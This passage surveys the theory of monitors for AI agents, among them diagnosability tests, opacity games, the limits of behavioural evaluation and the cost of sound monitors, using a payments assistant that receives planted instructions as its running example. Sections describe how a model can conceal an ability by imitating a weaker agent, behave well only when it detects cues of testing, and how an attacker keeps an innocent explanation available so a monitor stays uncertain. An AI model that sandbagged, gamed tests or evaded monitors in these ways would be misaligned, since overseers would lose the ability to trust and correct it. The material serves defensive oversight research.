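The deadline is essential. If a supplier may never complain, a planted transfer can leave the same log as a genuine one forever, and the system is not diagnosable. If suppliers always complain eventually but have no deadline, the monitor will flag every theft at some point, but it can never clear an external transfer because a complaint may still come. Bollig gives an abstract example of such a system, where every fault eventually shows but no fixed delay is long enough to catch them all.

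Missing entries can also be evidence. In another of Bollig's examples, the system gives a visible signal at every step except the one where the fault occurs. An observer who counts the steps recognises the fault immediately.

To test for diagnosability, the operator compares two copies of the system:

1. Start both copies in the initial state.
2. Move them in every way that gives both the same observations, and record each pair of states they reach.
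3. Look for a loop of pairs in which one copy has had a fault and the other has not.

If such a loop exists, the copies can repeat it indefinitely, so no delay is long enough. If none exists, any two such plays must give different observations within a bounded number of steps, because there are only finitely many pairs.

In the payments log example, one copy carries out a genuine transfer and the other a planted one, both after an external item. Both logs can read "no dispute" for 29 days. By day 30, the copy with the planted transfer must show "dispute" and the other cannot, so the pair cannot continue with matching logs. If the supplier may stay silent, both copies can show "no dispute" forever, and the test finds a loop.

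This test takes much less computation than building all belief supports. A model with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs but up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 supports. Pairs are enough because a single innocent play with the same log makes the monitor uncertain. *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (2020) notes that researchers have proved the problem NL-complete, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

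Building the monitor in advance is harder. According to Cassez's *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010), it takes exponential time because it amounts to tabulating the supports. An operator can instead update the current support as each log line arrives, which Yin notes takes only polynomial time per step.

The usual tests for whether a system is diagnosable assume that it never halts and never runs forever without giving an observation. Moreira, Jesus and Basilio published a test in 2011 that they believed needed no such assumptions. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) shows that their test can give wrong answers when the assumptions don't hold. The repair suggested by Moreira et al., adding a silent loop wherever the system can halt, can itself change whether the system is diagnosable.

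Yin's definition only considers what happens long enough after a fault, so a system that halts straight after every fault passes trivially. If a silent loop (one that produces no observations) is added, the same system runs forever and the fault may go unrecognised. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) gives a polynomial-time test that works even for systems that can halt or loop silently. The payments game can do neither, since every state has a next state and every step gives an observation. But if the real assistant can crash or the log can stop producing entries, the operator has to include an observation such as "no entry".

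Splitting the work among monitors makes the test harder. Zhang points out that the problem is PSPACE-hard when several monitors each see a different log and at least one of them must recognise each fault, so a polynomial-time test is unlikely to exist.

### When the hidden side tries to prevent proof

An attacker who knows about the monitor may try to always keep an innocent explanation available. *Opacity Issues in Games with Imperfect Information* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Bozzelli, 2011) studies this as a game. The players move as in the payments game, but some states are secret. The monitor wins if its belief support ever consists only of secret states, because it then knows that the current state is secret. Otherwise, the opponent wins and the play is called opaque.

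Secret states may be violations that an attacker wants to conceal. They may also be facts that the company wants to keep from its own monitor, such as which payments are sick pay. There are two problems to decide:

- **Opacity-violate:** does the monitor have a strategy that makes it certain at some point, whatever the opponent does?
- **Opacity-guarantee:** does the opponent have a strategy that keeps the monitor uncertain forever, whatever the monitor does?

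Sometimes neither the monitor nor the intruder can guarantee the outcome it wants. Suppose an intruder has to leave a trail in one of two logs, and the monitor can copy one log before the intruder erases both. The secret state is the one in which the monitor holds the trail. The monitor cannot be sure of copying the log that contains the trail, and the intruder cannot be sure that the monitor will copy the other one.

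To solve the opacity-violate problem, Maubert and colleagues use a game on belief supports, in which the monitor tries to reach a support containing only secret states. This game does not solve the opacity-guarantee problem because it gives the opponent too much power. With the two logs, the opponent could answer "nothing found" whichever log the monitor copied, without having committed to a hiding place. Each position in the game for that problem therefore includes the true state as well as the support. The opponent chooses the next true state, and the usual update gives the new support.

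Both problems are EXPTIME-complete, so the time any general method needs grows exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case. Even if the monitor only watches, checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, according to Yin. Opacity is harder to check than diagnosability because one pair of look-alike plays is enough to rule out diagnosability. To show that opacity fails, the check has to find a log with no innocent explanation, which requires keeping track of every explanation.

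An opponent that can avoid secret states altogether wins without committing a violation, so a win does not always mean that the opponent can hide one. An operator who wants to know whether thefts can go unproven should therefore test for diagnosability, which considers only plays in which a fault occurs.

### Telling two systems apart by their frequencies

Belief supports don't include probabilities, so a monitor that knows the probabilities can sometimes learn more. Suppose that after each external item, a working assistant proposes a transfer with probability 40%, and one with a faulty update does so with probability 60%, independently each time. Either assistant can produce any log, so a support containing both stays mixed forever. But if the monitor reads 100 external items and guesses "faulty" when at least half led to a transfer, it is wrong at most about 3% of the time, whichever assistant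 is running.

Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, work out when a monitor can tell from a single log which of two known hidden Markov chains produced it. A hidden Markov chain moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces an observation in each state. Two chains are distinguishable if, for every error rate ε above zero, some monitor names the right chain with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever of the two is running.

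The answer depends on the total variation distance between the chains,

*d* = max |Pr₁(*E*) − Pr₂(*E*)|,

where *E* ranges over sets of infinite logs and Pr₁ and Pr₂ are the probabilities that each chain gives to them. Kiefer and Sistla prove that the chains are distinguishable exactly when *d* = 1. There is then a set of logs that one chain produces with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. For the two assistants, it is the set of logs in which transfers follow 40% of external items in the long run.

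Two chains can differ without being distinguishable. If the assistants differed only on their first external item and behaved identically afterwards, *d* would be 0.2, and watching longer would not help the monitor tell them apart. Restarting the assistant many times would help, because each restart gives a new first item.

A computer can check in polynomial time whether two chains are distinguishable. If they are, the number of observations needed for an error rate ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), and Kiefer and Sistla also build a monitor that errs in only one direction.

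For payments, this counting method can show that the faulty assistant is running, but not which of its transfers were wrong. It also requires fixed, known probabilities, which the monitor may not have when an outsider plants instructions, because the outsider can choose how often to do so.

### What a test before deployment can show

Operators also test agents before deployment, on inputs they choose. They often want to show that a model lacks some ability, such as noticing when nobody is checking a payment. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behaviour alone cannot show that an ability is missing unless the model cooperates.

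Mahran describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. An examinee is at least as sharp as its evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. In his "echo test," the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from the original.

One of his examples has 20 inputs, each a worked solution with either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer. One examinee also reads the reasoning, but always replies with a valid solution that has the same final answer. Another examinee cannot judge reasoning and gives the same replies. Both pass, and the evaluator cannot discover that the first can tell valid reasoning from flawed. A third examinee misreads every 8 as a 3, so it gives the same reply to both and must fail on one of them.

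The general proof follows the same lines. Let *p*(*s*) be what the examinee perceives when it receives input *s*, and let *q*(*s*) be what the evaluator perceives. If the examinee is at least as sharp, *p*(*s*) determines *q*(*s*), so there is a function *h* with

*q*(*s*) = *h*(*p*(*s*)).

The examinee can apply *h* to what it perceives and then reply as an agent with only the evaluator's view would, so that its finer distinctions never affect its replies. But it cannot reply differently to two inputs that look the same to it, so it fails if no single reply is acceptable for both.

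Passing the echo test on all inputs therefore proves that the examinee draws at least the distinctions the evaluator draws, but sets no upper limit on how many more it draws. Pressing the examinee harder does not strengthen this result, but using a sharper evaluator does, as does adding another that separates inputs the first does not. Passing does not prove competence, since a program that can only copy its input also passes.

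An evaluator that treats failure on the echo test as a sign of hidden ability will therefore flag honest examinees that are weaker than itself and miss any stronger examinee that successfully poses as its equal.

The proof assumes that agents are deterministic, always giving the same reply to the same input. If replies are random, a weak examinee can pass by luck. Suppose it cannot tell two inputs apart, and a share λ of its replies would be acceptable for one of them. At most 1 − λ can then be acceptable for the other, so it passes on both with probability at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than 1/4. If the evaluator repeats both inputs *m* times, the probability falls to at most 4⁻ᵐ, which is below 0.1% when *m* = 5.

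Mahran also assumes that agents carry no memory from one input to the next, but many deployed agents do. If such an agent knew the order of the questions, it could give the right reply to each of two inputs that it cannot tell apart. The floor is also uncertain because any real evaluator can test only some inputs and may miss the pair that the examinee confuses. None of this creates a ceiling, since an agent with randomness or memory can still ignore both and imitate a weaker agent. But the imitation may be hard in practice, because the examinee has to know how its evaluator perceives the inputs and work out the right replies.

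Evaluators can avoid the bound by changing the model. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding noise produces a different model, and it may have disrupted the original model's concealment of its ability before it damaged the ability itself.

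### Tests that an agent can recognise

Mahran's concealing examinee imitates a weaker agent on every input. An agent that behaves well only during tests has an easier task, since the tests cover only part of what it will meet. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a theorem about such agents. A hypothesis here is a complete account of how an agent behaves in every situation, including how it responds to cues that a test is under way. The theorem makes three assumptions:

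- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses include agents whose behaviour can depend on cues correlated with testing.
- Two of the hypotheses agree on everything in the test and differ elsewhere.

The two hypotheses then give every possible test result the same probability, so no analysis of the results can favour one over the other. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so the main question is whether real models are flexible enough to satisfy it.

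A simulation shows how much two agents that perform alike in tests can differ in deployment. Each agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails always line the bridge in the tests, but in deployment they are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

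A passed test leaves both agents possible, so the evaluator is in the same position as a monitor with a mixed belief support. A failed test is more informative, because an agent that steps into lava during a test does not avoid lava everywhere.

Weakening the assumptions helps to varying degrees. If agents could follow only very simple policies, such as those with no memory or way to represent context, tests could in principle identify the right hypothesis. Santos-Grueiro does not expect large language models to be this limited. More tests rule out more hypotheses, but some remain as long as the tests are incomplete.

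Hiding the cues limits how differently an agent can behave. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the agent sees and whether it is in a test, which measures how much its view reveals about the test. If tests and deployment are equally likely, the total variation distance *V* between the agent's actions in the two settings satisfies

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

With *I* = 0.005 (in natural units), no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than in tests, which is still a large margin if the action is paying a thief. With *I* at 0.5 or more, the bound allows any difference. *I* must also count everything the agent acts on, including unrealistic invoices that distinguish a test from deployment even if nothing in the test mentions testing.

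An evaluator can also examine the model's internal activity. Two agents that act identically in a test may compute their actions differently, and a record of that activity could then distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can do this reliably. Mahran adds that a tool that reads a model's internal state can give the same reading for two inputs even when the model distinguishes between them.

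## The computing time and memory a sound monitor needs

An operator needs computing time and memory to find a sound monitor before the agent goes into service, and then to run it at every step. Running it usually takes little of either, because each update of the belief support involves only the states in the current support and their possible successors. The support can be stored in one bit per state, or 125 kilobytes for a model with a million states. If each of those states has ten possible successors, an update takes at most about ten million lookups, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second.

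Finding the monitor can cost far more, because the fixed-point test may have to consider every support that could arise.

### How the number of supports grows

Suppose the log does not show *k* yes-or-no facts, such as whether an instruction is planted, whether the supplier has changed banks, and whether a clerk has phoned to check. Each combination of answers is a state, so there are 2ᵏ states. Any non-empty set of states might be a support.

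| Hidden facts | States | Possible supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

Each additional fact roughly squares the number of supports. With six facts there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ supports, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 585 years to check them all. The computing resources needed to run the monitor also grow, but more slowly. Storing a support over 20 hidden facts takes up to 131 kilobytes, and storing one over 40 takes up to 137 gigabytes.

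These numbers are upper limits. In the payments game, only seven of the 511 possible supports arise.

### What the theorems measure

Complexity theorems relate the time a computer needs to the length of its input, so their results depend on how the operator writes the game down. An explicit graph lists every state and transition, as the nine-row payments table does. A compact description lists the hidden facts and the rules for how they change, and the computer works out the states. A compact description of ten yes-or-no facts may fit on half a page, but the explicit graph has 1,024 states.

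On an explicit graph, a monitor that sees the whole state is easy to compute. Doyen and Raskin give a method for safety games whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. For a monitor that sees only part of the state, Berwanger and Doyen prove in *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (2008) that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues report the same increase for reachability objectives, where the player has to reach a target state. These can be solved in polynomial time with perfect information but are EXPTIME-complete without it. According to *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012), safety games stay in this class if the opponent also sees only part of the state, although some objectives that involve probabilities are harder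 or even undecidable.

Reif obtained a doubly exponential bound, but for compactly described games. The two results agree because a game's graph can be exponentially larger than its description, and solving the game can take time exponential in the size of the graph. The choice of input can also make hidden information seem to add no computing time. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a claim by Kupferman and Vardi that imperfect information does not make the problem harder to solve. In that work the input is a logical formula, and the problem already takes exponential time or more when the player sees everything.

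A monitor that sees nothing is easier to analyse than one that sees a little. Its strategy is a fixed sequence of choices, and each choice leads from the current support to exactly one next support. A program can therefore search for a safe sequence while keeping only a few supports in memory. Jones (1977), in *Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information*, showed that solving a simple game on graphs needs polynomial space when the game is played blindfold, though polynomial time is enough with perfect information. Polynomial space means that memory grows polynomially with the size of the game, while the time may still be exponential. *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games* places games with no loops in the same class, which would cover an agent whose sessions always end after a fixed number of steps.

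*Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) extends the theory to teams and gives an exponential-time method for compactly described games with perfect information.

| Input | What the monitor sees | Cost of deciding whether it can win | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit graph | everything | linear time | Doyen and Raskin |
| Explicit graph | nothing | polynomial space | Jones |
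| Explicit graph without loops | part | polynomial space | *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games* |
| Explicit graph | part | exponential time | Berwanger and Doyen |
| Compact description | everything | exponential time | Reif and Peterson |
| Compact description | nothing | exponential space | Reif |
| Compact description | part | doubly exponential time | Reif |
| Compact description | two monitors, each seeing something the other does not | no algorithm exists | Reif and Peterson |

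### Why a partial view costs so much

Chatterjee and colleagues detail Reif's proof that any exponential-time problem can be turned into a game with imperfect information. The proof starts from an alternating Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape while two sides take turns choosing its next instruction. Deciding whether the first side can force the machine to accept its input is as hard as any exponential-time problem, even if the tape is short.

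Say the tape has 100 cells, each holding 0, 1 or a blank. It can then have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, different contents, far too many to give each its own state. The game therefore keeps track of the machine's head and program but of only one cell:

1. Before the machine starts, player 2 secretly picks a cell. The state records the cell's number and symbol, but player 1's observation omits both.
2. On her turns, player 1 picks an instruction. She also has to announce the symbol under the head and the symbol at the head's next position.
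3. If she gets the secret cell's symbol wrong, she loses at once.
4. On his turns, player 2 picks an instruction that fits the announced symbol, and player 1 sees which one.
5. Player 1 wins if the machine accepts.

Player 1 doesn't know which cell player 2 is checking, so she has to be right about all 100. Player 1 can therefore win exactly when the first side can force the machine to accept.

The game has only 30,000 combinations of head position, secret cell and symbol, multiplied by a factor that depends on the machine's program. But each belief support contains one state for each of the 100 cells that player 2 may have picked, and each state records that cell's symbol. Together these states record the whole tape, so different tapes give different supports.

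Some exponential-time problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so no future algorithm can remove this cost for all games.

The proof concerns reaching a state, but a sound monitor has to avoid one. Berwanger and Doyen convert the first objective into the second by, in effect, setting a deadline. If player 1 can force the machine to accept, she can do so within a number of steps at most exponential in the size of the graph. Requiring her never to let the deadline pass without acceptance is a safety objective. They use prime numbers to build a clock that counts this high with few states.

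### How much a monitor may have to remember

The same clock shows how much memory a sound monitor may need. In a version for payments, an attacker controls one of three suppliers' accounts, and the log doesn't show which. Planted invoices arrive every second day if the attacker controls supplier A, every third day for B, and every fifth day for C. Each day the company pays one supplier or nobody. It must not pay the attacker's supplier on a day with a planted invoice, and its contracts require it to pay a supplier on any day without one.

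On each of the first 29 days, at least one of 2, 3 and 5 does not divide the day's number. Paying the corresponding supplier is safe, since no planted invoice can come from there that day. Paying nobody is not safe, because the attacker might control that supplier. On day 30, a planted invoice has arrived whichever account the attacker controls, so the company must pay nobody. The monitor therefore has to count to 30, although the model has only 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 states apart from the start and the forbidden state. With the first ten primes, the model has 129 such states and the monitor must count to 6,469,693,230.

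Berwanger and Doyen say such strategies need memory of exponential size, by which they mean the number of values the memory can take. A counter with 6.5 billion values fits in 33 bits, and a monitor that computes its belief support never needs more than one bit per state. Exponential memory becomes a practical problem when someone wants to write out the monitor's rule as a table, for instance so an auditor can read it, because the table may need billions of rows.

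### Several monitors that cannot pool what they see

A company may have one monitor in the accounts department that reads the mailbox log and another at the bank that sees the history of the receiving account. If each immediately tells the other everything it sees, the two work as one monitor. Reif and Peterson likewise merge players with identical views.

If each monitor sees something the other does not and they cannot exchange it, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide for every such game whether the monitors have a pair of strategies that guarantees safety. Reif and Peterson cite their own 1979 proof for a three-player game and add that the result extends to every arrangement in which the partners' views are not nested. *Games with a Weak Adversary* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2014) also describes games on graphs as undecidable in general when two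 players who each have only partial information cooperate against a third.

One belief support per monitor is no longer enough, because the right action for the accounts monitor depends on what the bank's monitor will do. That depends in turn on the bank monitor's beliefs about what the accounts monitor has seen, and so on. There may be no finite list of these nested beliefs.

This rules out a general test, but an operator may still be able to prove that a particular pair of monitors is sound. In the payments game, where blocking does no harm, two monitors that can each block a transfer are sound together if either would be sound alone.

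The problem also becomes decidable if the views are nested, so that one monitor sees everything the other sees. Reif and Peterson remove the hidden information one view at a time, and each removal adds an exponential to the running time. For a compactly described game, the time is doubly exponential with one partial view and triply exponential with two. With three hidden facts, a double exponential is 2⁸, or 256, and a triple exponential is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001) proves that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

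*Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) gives a solution that does not require nested views. If the gaps in what the partners know always close after finitely many steps, the game reduces to one with perfect information between a single coordinator and nature. A nightly reconciliation that told both monitors exactly which transfers were genuine would close these gaps. If the company can send both logs to one monitor, that is simpler.

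### Storing only the largest sets

A monitor that can win from one support can also win from any subset of it, so a program needs to store only the surviving supports that no other surviving support contains. Such a collection is called an antichain.

The database migration is small enough to work through. M is the running migration, and deleting the old column is safe in state A but harmful in state B. F is a harmless ending and H a harmful one. The test starts with the set of all acceptable states, {M, A, B, F}, which stands for its 15 non-empty subsets. (These states give different observations, so the set itself can never be a support. It is only a short way of writing its subsets.)

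| Round | Sets stored | Subsets they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {M, A, B, F} | 15 |
| 1 | {M, A, F} and {M, B, F} | 11 |
| 2 | {A, F} and {B, F} | 5 |

In round 1, "allow" avoids harm for one more step from M, A and F, and "block" does so from M, B and F. In round 2, the program removes M from both sets because both choices lead from M to the support {A, B}, which neither stored set contains. Round 3 changes nothing. Neither final set contains the initial support {M}, so the program reaches the same answer as the full test without storing more than two sets.

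Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Alpaga*, built a solver on this method. It also stores strategies compactly, as a list of large sets with a choice for each. The payments monitor needs only two rows:

- If the support lies inside {W, I, G, P, I′, D}, allow.
- Otherwise, if it lies inside {W, I, G, P, I′, G′, P′, D}, block.

These rows give the sound monitor with 38 false blocks. An operator should check how a solver shortens such a list. One of Alpaga's rules deletes a row if another row of equal or higher priority covers all its supports. With equal priorities, that rule would delete the first row here, and the remaining monitor would block all 100 transfers. The solver only has to guarantee a sound monitor, and this one would still be sound.

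Antichains can still be very large in the worst case. For a model with 32 states, an antichain can have up to 601,080,390 sets, none of which contains another. Berwanger and colleagues also expect each round to take time exponential in the number of observations. Alpaga uses binary decision diagrams, which store large collections of sets in compressed form, to reduce this in practice.

### Policies in a restricted language

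An operator can also reduce the computing time and memory a monitor needs by limiting what a policy can express. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines a basic check of whether a written policy can ever forbid anything. A policy that can't is probably a mistake, so a tool for writing policies should catch it.

Ray proves that this check is undecidable if the policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Such a policy can imitate any computer program, running one step of it for each action the agent takes, and forbid something only if the program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a policy ever forbids anything would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Enforcing the policy remains easy, because the monitor only has to update the counters and refuse any action that would break a rule.

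The check needs only polynomial space if counters never decrease and each rule compares a single counter with a fixed number. Rules of this form can express spending caps and bans such as "send nothing after the user revokes access". Two simplifications reduce the space needed. Suppose the company allows at most 10,000 dollars a day to any one supplier, in whole dollars. Once a total exceeds the cap, the exact amount no longer matters, so a counter needs only 10,002 values, which are 0 to 10,000 and "over". And because each supplier has its own counter, the check needs to track only one supplier's total to determine whether the cap can be broken. For 1,000 suppliers, it covers 10,002 values instead of 10,002¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

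Small changes to a policy can take it outside this fragment. A rule that subtracts refunds from a running total needs a counter that can go down. A rule that caps total payments to one supplier at the total paid to another compares two counters, and Ray notes that such comparisons can give counters that only rise the power of counters that can fall. Daily caps stay within the fragment because each day can start a new counter, but the monitor then needs a trustworthy clock.

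At run time, the monitor's work per action is polynomial in the lengths of the policy and the action, and logarithmic in the number of suppliers on record. But these results assume that the monitor can evaluate every condition in the policy. It can enforce a cap on payments because the log shows amounts and payees, but it cannot enforce "never pay on a planted instruction" because the log does not show whether an instruction was planted. If an operator replaces that rule with a cap, the policy takes little computation to check, but an outsider can still steal up to the cap.

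### Worst cases and typical cases

The games in the hardness proofs are artificial, and worst-case bounds are a poor guide to how long a typical model takes. Many games are manageable, as Verena's results on Pan and colleagues' test problems showed. Berwanger and colleagues gave Alpaga the outline of two programs that share a resource, with a list of possible waiting conditions. The programs must never use the resource at the same time, and neither may wait forever. Alpaga found a strategy that corresponds to Peterson's protocol, a well-known solution. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games (Long Version)* (2025) reports that antichain methods have generally performed well against other approaches in experiments.

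Newer results are more mixed. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026) tests programs on a related kind of game, in which a player doesn't know how many opponents she has. An older depth-first search was faster on artificial games that she could win, but the antichain programs were faster on many that she could not win, and they handled much larger games built from logical formulas. The antichain programs also do more work, since they find every position from which she can win. Typical performance therefore depends on the family of games, and these benchmarks do not model deployed AI agents.

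*Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) proves that reachability with imperfect information remains EXPTIME-hard even on graphs that score very low on two measures of how tangled their loops are.

Large models are likely when agents have memory. If the payments assistant has an address book with 30 accounts and any of them may be planted, the address book alone gives the model 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. The operator can avoid this if the entries are independent, meaning that one entry can't change another and log lines about one give no information about the rest. The monitor can then keep 30 small supports, each "genuine", "planted" or "either". Ray's treatment of suppliers relies on the same kind of independence, as do shields that engineers build in parts. The entries are not independent if a planted one can cause the assistant to rewrite others.

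An attacker can change how often planted invoices arrive but cannot lengthen the operator's calculation once the model is fixed. The operator can therefore run the test, and if it finishes, the worst-case bound no longer matters. If it does not finish, the operator can propose a monitor by hand and check it against Pan and colleagues' three conditions. The work this check requires is proportional to the number of transitions times the number of values in the monitor's memory.

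Another option is to simplify the model by giving player 2 more freedom. For example, if player 2 can decide afresh at every transfer whether an account is planted, the model no longer has to record the status of all 30 accounts. Every play of the original game is still possible in the simplified one, so a monitor that is sound in the simplified game is also sound in the original. But that monitor would have to keep blocking transfers to an account even after a clerk had confirmed it was genuine.

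## Monitors that randomise and guarantees with a probability

A sound monitor has to succeed in every possible play. Some oversight tasks are impossible by that standard, but a monitor that randomises its choices can accomplish them with probability 1. If the operator knows how likely the hidden events are, a monitor can estimate how risky an action is instead of treating all possibilities alike.

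### A search that needs a coin

Suppose an outsider has hidden a false account number in either the company's address book or its saved payment templates, and can move it between the two during the day. Each night the monitor can search one of the two places, and it wins if it ever finds the number.

A monitor with a fixed schedule, such as alternating between the two places, can fail forever, because the number may be in the place it leaves unchecked every night. The same is true of any deterministic rule, so no deterministic monitor is sure winning.

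A monitor that flips a fair coin each night picks the right place with probability 1/2, wherever the number is. The probability of ten failures in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the probability of never finding the number is 0. This strategy is almost-sure winning, which means it reaches its objective with probability 1 whatever player 2 does. It is not sure winning, because the coin could in principle come up wrong every night.

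The search is a version of an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, in which player 2 keeps moving to one of two states that look alike and player 1 has to guess which. Player 2 has no sure-winning strategy in this game either. The coin helps only because player 1 cannot see the state. In turn-based games where both players see everything, a player who can win with probability 1 can also win for sure.

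The outsider may know the monitor's program and every past flip, but must not be able to predict the next flip. An outsider who can read the seed of the monitor's random number generator can predict every flip, so the monitor is in effect following a fixed schedule.

### Why a coin does not prevent violations

Chatterjee and colleagues note that almost-sure and sure winning coincide for safety objectives. If some play under a randomised strategy enters a forbidden state, it does so after finitely many steps. Those steps require finitely many coin results, each with positive probability, and player 2 can make the moves that lead there. The violation therefore has positive probability, so the strategy is not almost-sure winning.

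In the payments game, a monitor might try to reduce its 38 false blocks by allowing a random 1% of the transfers that follow external items. An outsider who plants 100 instructions that the assistant obeys then gets at least one payment with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This probability approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows.

A deadline has the same effect on the search. "Find the number within ten nights" is a safety objective, like the 24-hour deadline for backups. Flipping the coin achieves it with probability 1,023/1,024, and no monitor can achieve it with probability 1. Almost-sure winning therefore means that the monitor will find the number eventually, but not necessarily before the assistant pays the account.

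### When the agent cannot see the monitor either

What player 2 sees does not affect sure winning, but it can affect almost-sure winning. For example, each search might take an hour to start, and the outsider might be able to move the number during that hour. If the outsider sees which place the monitor has chosen, it moves the number to the other one and never loses. If the choice is secret, the outsider has to move blindly, so the monitor's coin flip picks the right place half the time and the monitor wins almost surely.

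Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, analyse games in which each player receives private signals and sees neither the state nor the other's actions. One player wants to reach a target and the other wants to avoid it. They prove that every such game falls into one of three classes, which the search can illustrate:

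- The monitor wins almost surely, as it does when its choice is secret.
- The outsider wins surely, for example by using a third hiding place that the monitor cannot search.
- Each side can guarantee itself a positive probability of winning. This happens if the monitor may search only once and both sides choose at random.

In this single search, each side wins half the time. In general, a positive probability of winning may be worth little, because the opponent may be able to make it as small as it likes.

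Bertrand and colleagues use belief strategies to find out which class a game belongs to. A belief strategy picks uniformly at random from a set of actions that depends only on the player's belief support. The monitor's belief support leaves out states in which it has already reached the target, since it only needs a plan for when it has not.

The algorithm first finds the supports from which the outsider surely wins, using a fixed-point test like the one for sound monitors. The monitor must keep its own support from becoming one of these. Doing so may close off its routes to the target, which creates more supports to avoid. The algorithm therefore repeats the calculation until it finds no more. This takes doubly exponential time, partly because the outsider's strategy has to account for what the monitor might believe. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* proves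 that no method can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case.

If the monitor wins almost surely, there is a number *N* such that, whenever it has not yet reached the target, it does so within the next *N* steps with probability at least 1/2. The probability that it has not reached the target after 10*N* steps is therefore at most 1 in 1,024. The proof shows that *N* exists but does not calculate it, so an operator who needs a deadline has to work one out separately.

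Operators can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming a fully informed opponent. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) point out in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* that a player who wins against such an opponent also wins against a less informed one. Unlike a guarantee that relies on secrecy, this one still holds if the monitor's past choices leak.

### When the belief support is not enough

Some monitors may have to avoid randomising, for instance because auditors want to be able to reproduce every decision. Chatterjee and Doyen show that such a monitor may have to remember more than its belief support. In their example, player 2 secretly picks one of two states at the start, and player 1 sees nothing until she reaches the target. Her belief support stays the same throughout. If she always plays the same action, player 2 can defeat her by picking the state where that action fails, but she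 wins almost surely by alternating between two actions.

For a payments version, let the outsider hide the number once and leave it there. Each search now has only a 50% chance of finding the number even in the right place. A failed search rules nothing out, so the support after every night is {address book, templates}. A deterministic rule that depends only on the support searches the same place every night and may never find the number. A monitor that alternates searches the right place ten times in 20 nights and fails with probability 1 in 1,024. (Flipping a coin each night also works and needs no extra memory, but it leaves a failure probability of about 1 in 315 after 20 nights.)

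Chatterjee and Doyen solve such games by adding a second set to the belief support, listing the states for which the monitor has yet to make an attempt that could reach the target. In the search, this set starts as {address book, templates}. Searching the address book reduces it to {templates}, and searching the templates empties it, after which the monitor refills it. A monitor that keeps emptying the set wins almost surely. The calculation still takes exponential time when the opponent is fully informed.

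Randomising monitors can run into the same problem if they do not see their own choices. This could happen if a dispatcher sent each search at random to one of two services without recording which. An operator can avoid the problem by logging every random choice. If both sides have only partial information, a monitor that does not see its own choices can need more memory than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power *n*. Researchers had previously claimed that a single exponential was enough. An earlier version of *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* also covered players who do not see their own actions, until Chatterjee and Doyen pointed out a mistake in it.

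### When everything hidden is a matter of chance

Player 2 has so far been an opponent. If known probabilities govern all hidden events, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- finite sets of states, actions and signals
- a rule that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every pair of next state and signal
- a probability distribution over the initial states.

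The controller, here the monitor, observes its own actions and the signals but not the states. It can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and update it by Bayes' rule. When the assistant proposes a transfer after an external item, the belief assigns 95% to the genuine state and 5% to the planted state, because 38 of the 40 such transfers were genuine.

A guarantee can require a monitor to succeed with probability exactly 1, or only with probability as close to 1 as desired. Computer scientists call the second limit-sure winning. Suppose an outsider has taken over a supplier's mailbox, and each day the supplier has a 50% chance of regaining control if it has not already done so. Invoices are genuine once the supplier regains control, but the log does not show when this happens. After *n* days, the outsider is still in control with probability 1/2ⁿ. By waiting long enough,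 the monitor can bring the probability of a correct payment as close to 1 as required, but no finite wait makes it exactly 1.

*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) collects results on what computers can decide. The last column below covers revealing POMDPs, in which each new state has some chance of being announced to the monitor.

| Question | Any POMDP | Revealing POMDP |
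|---|---|---|
| Can the monitor reach a target with probability 1? | exponential time | exponential time |
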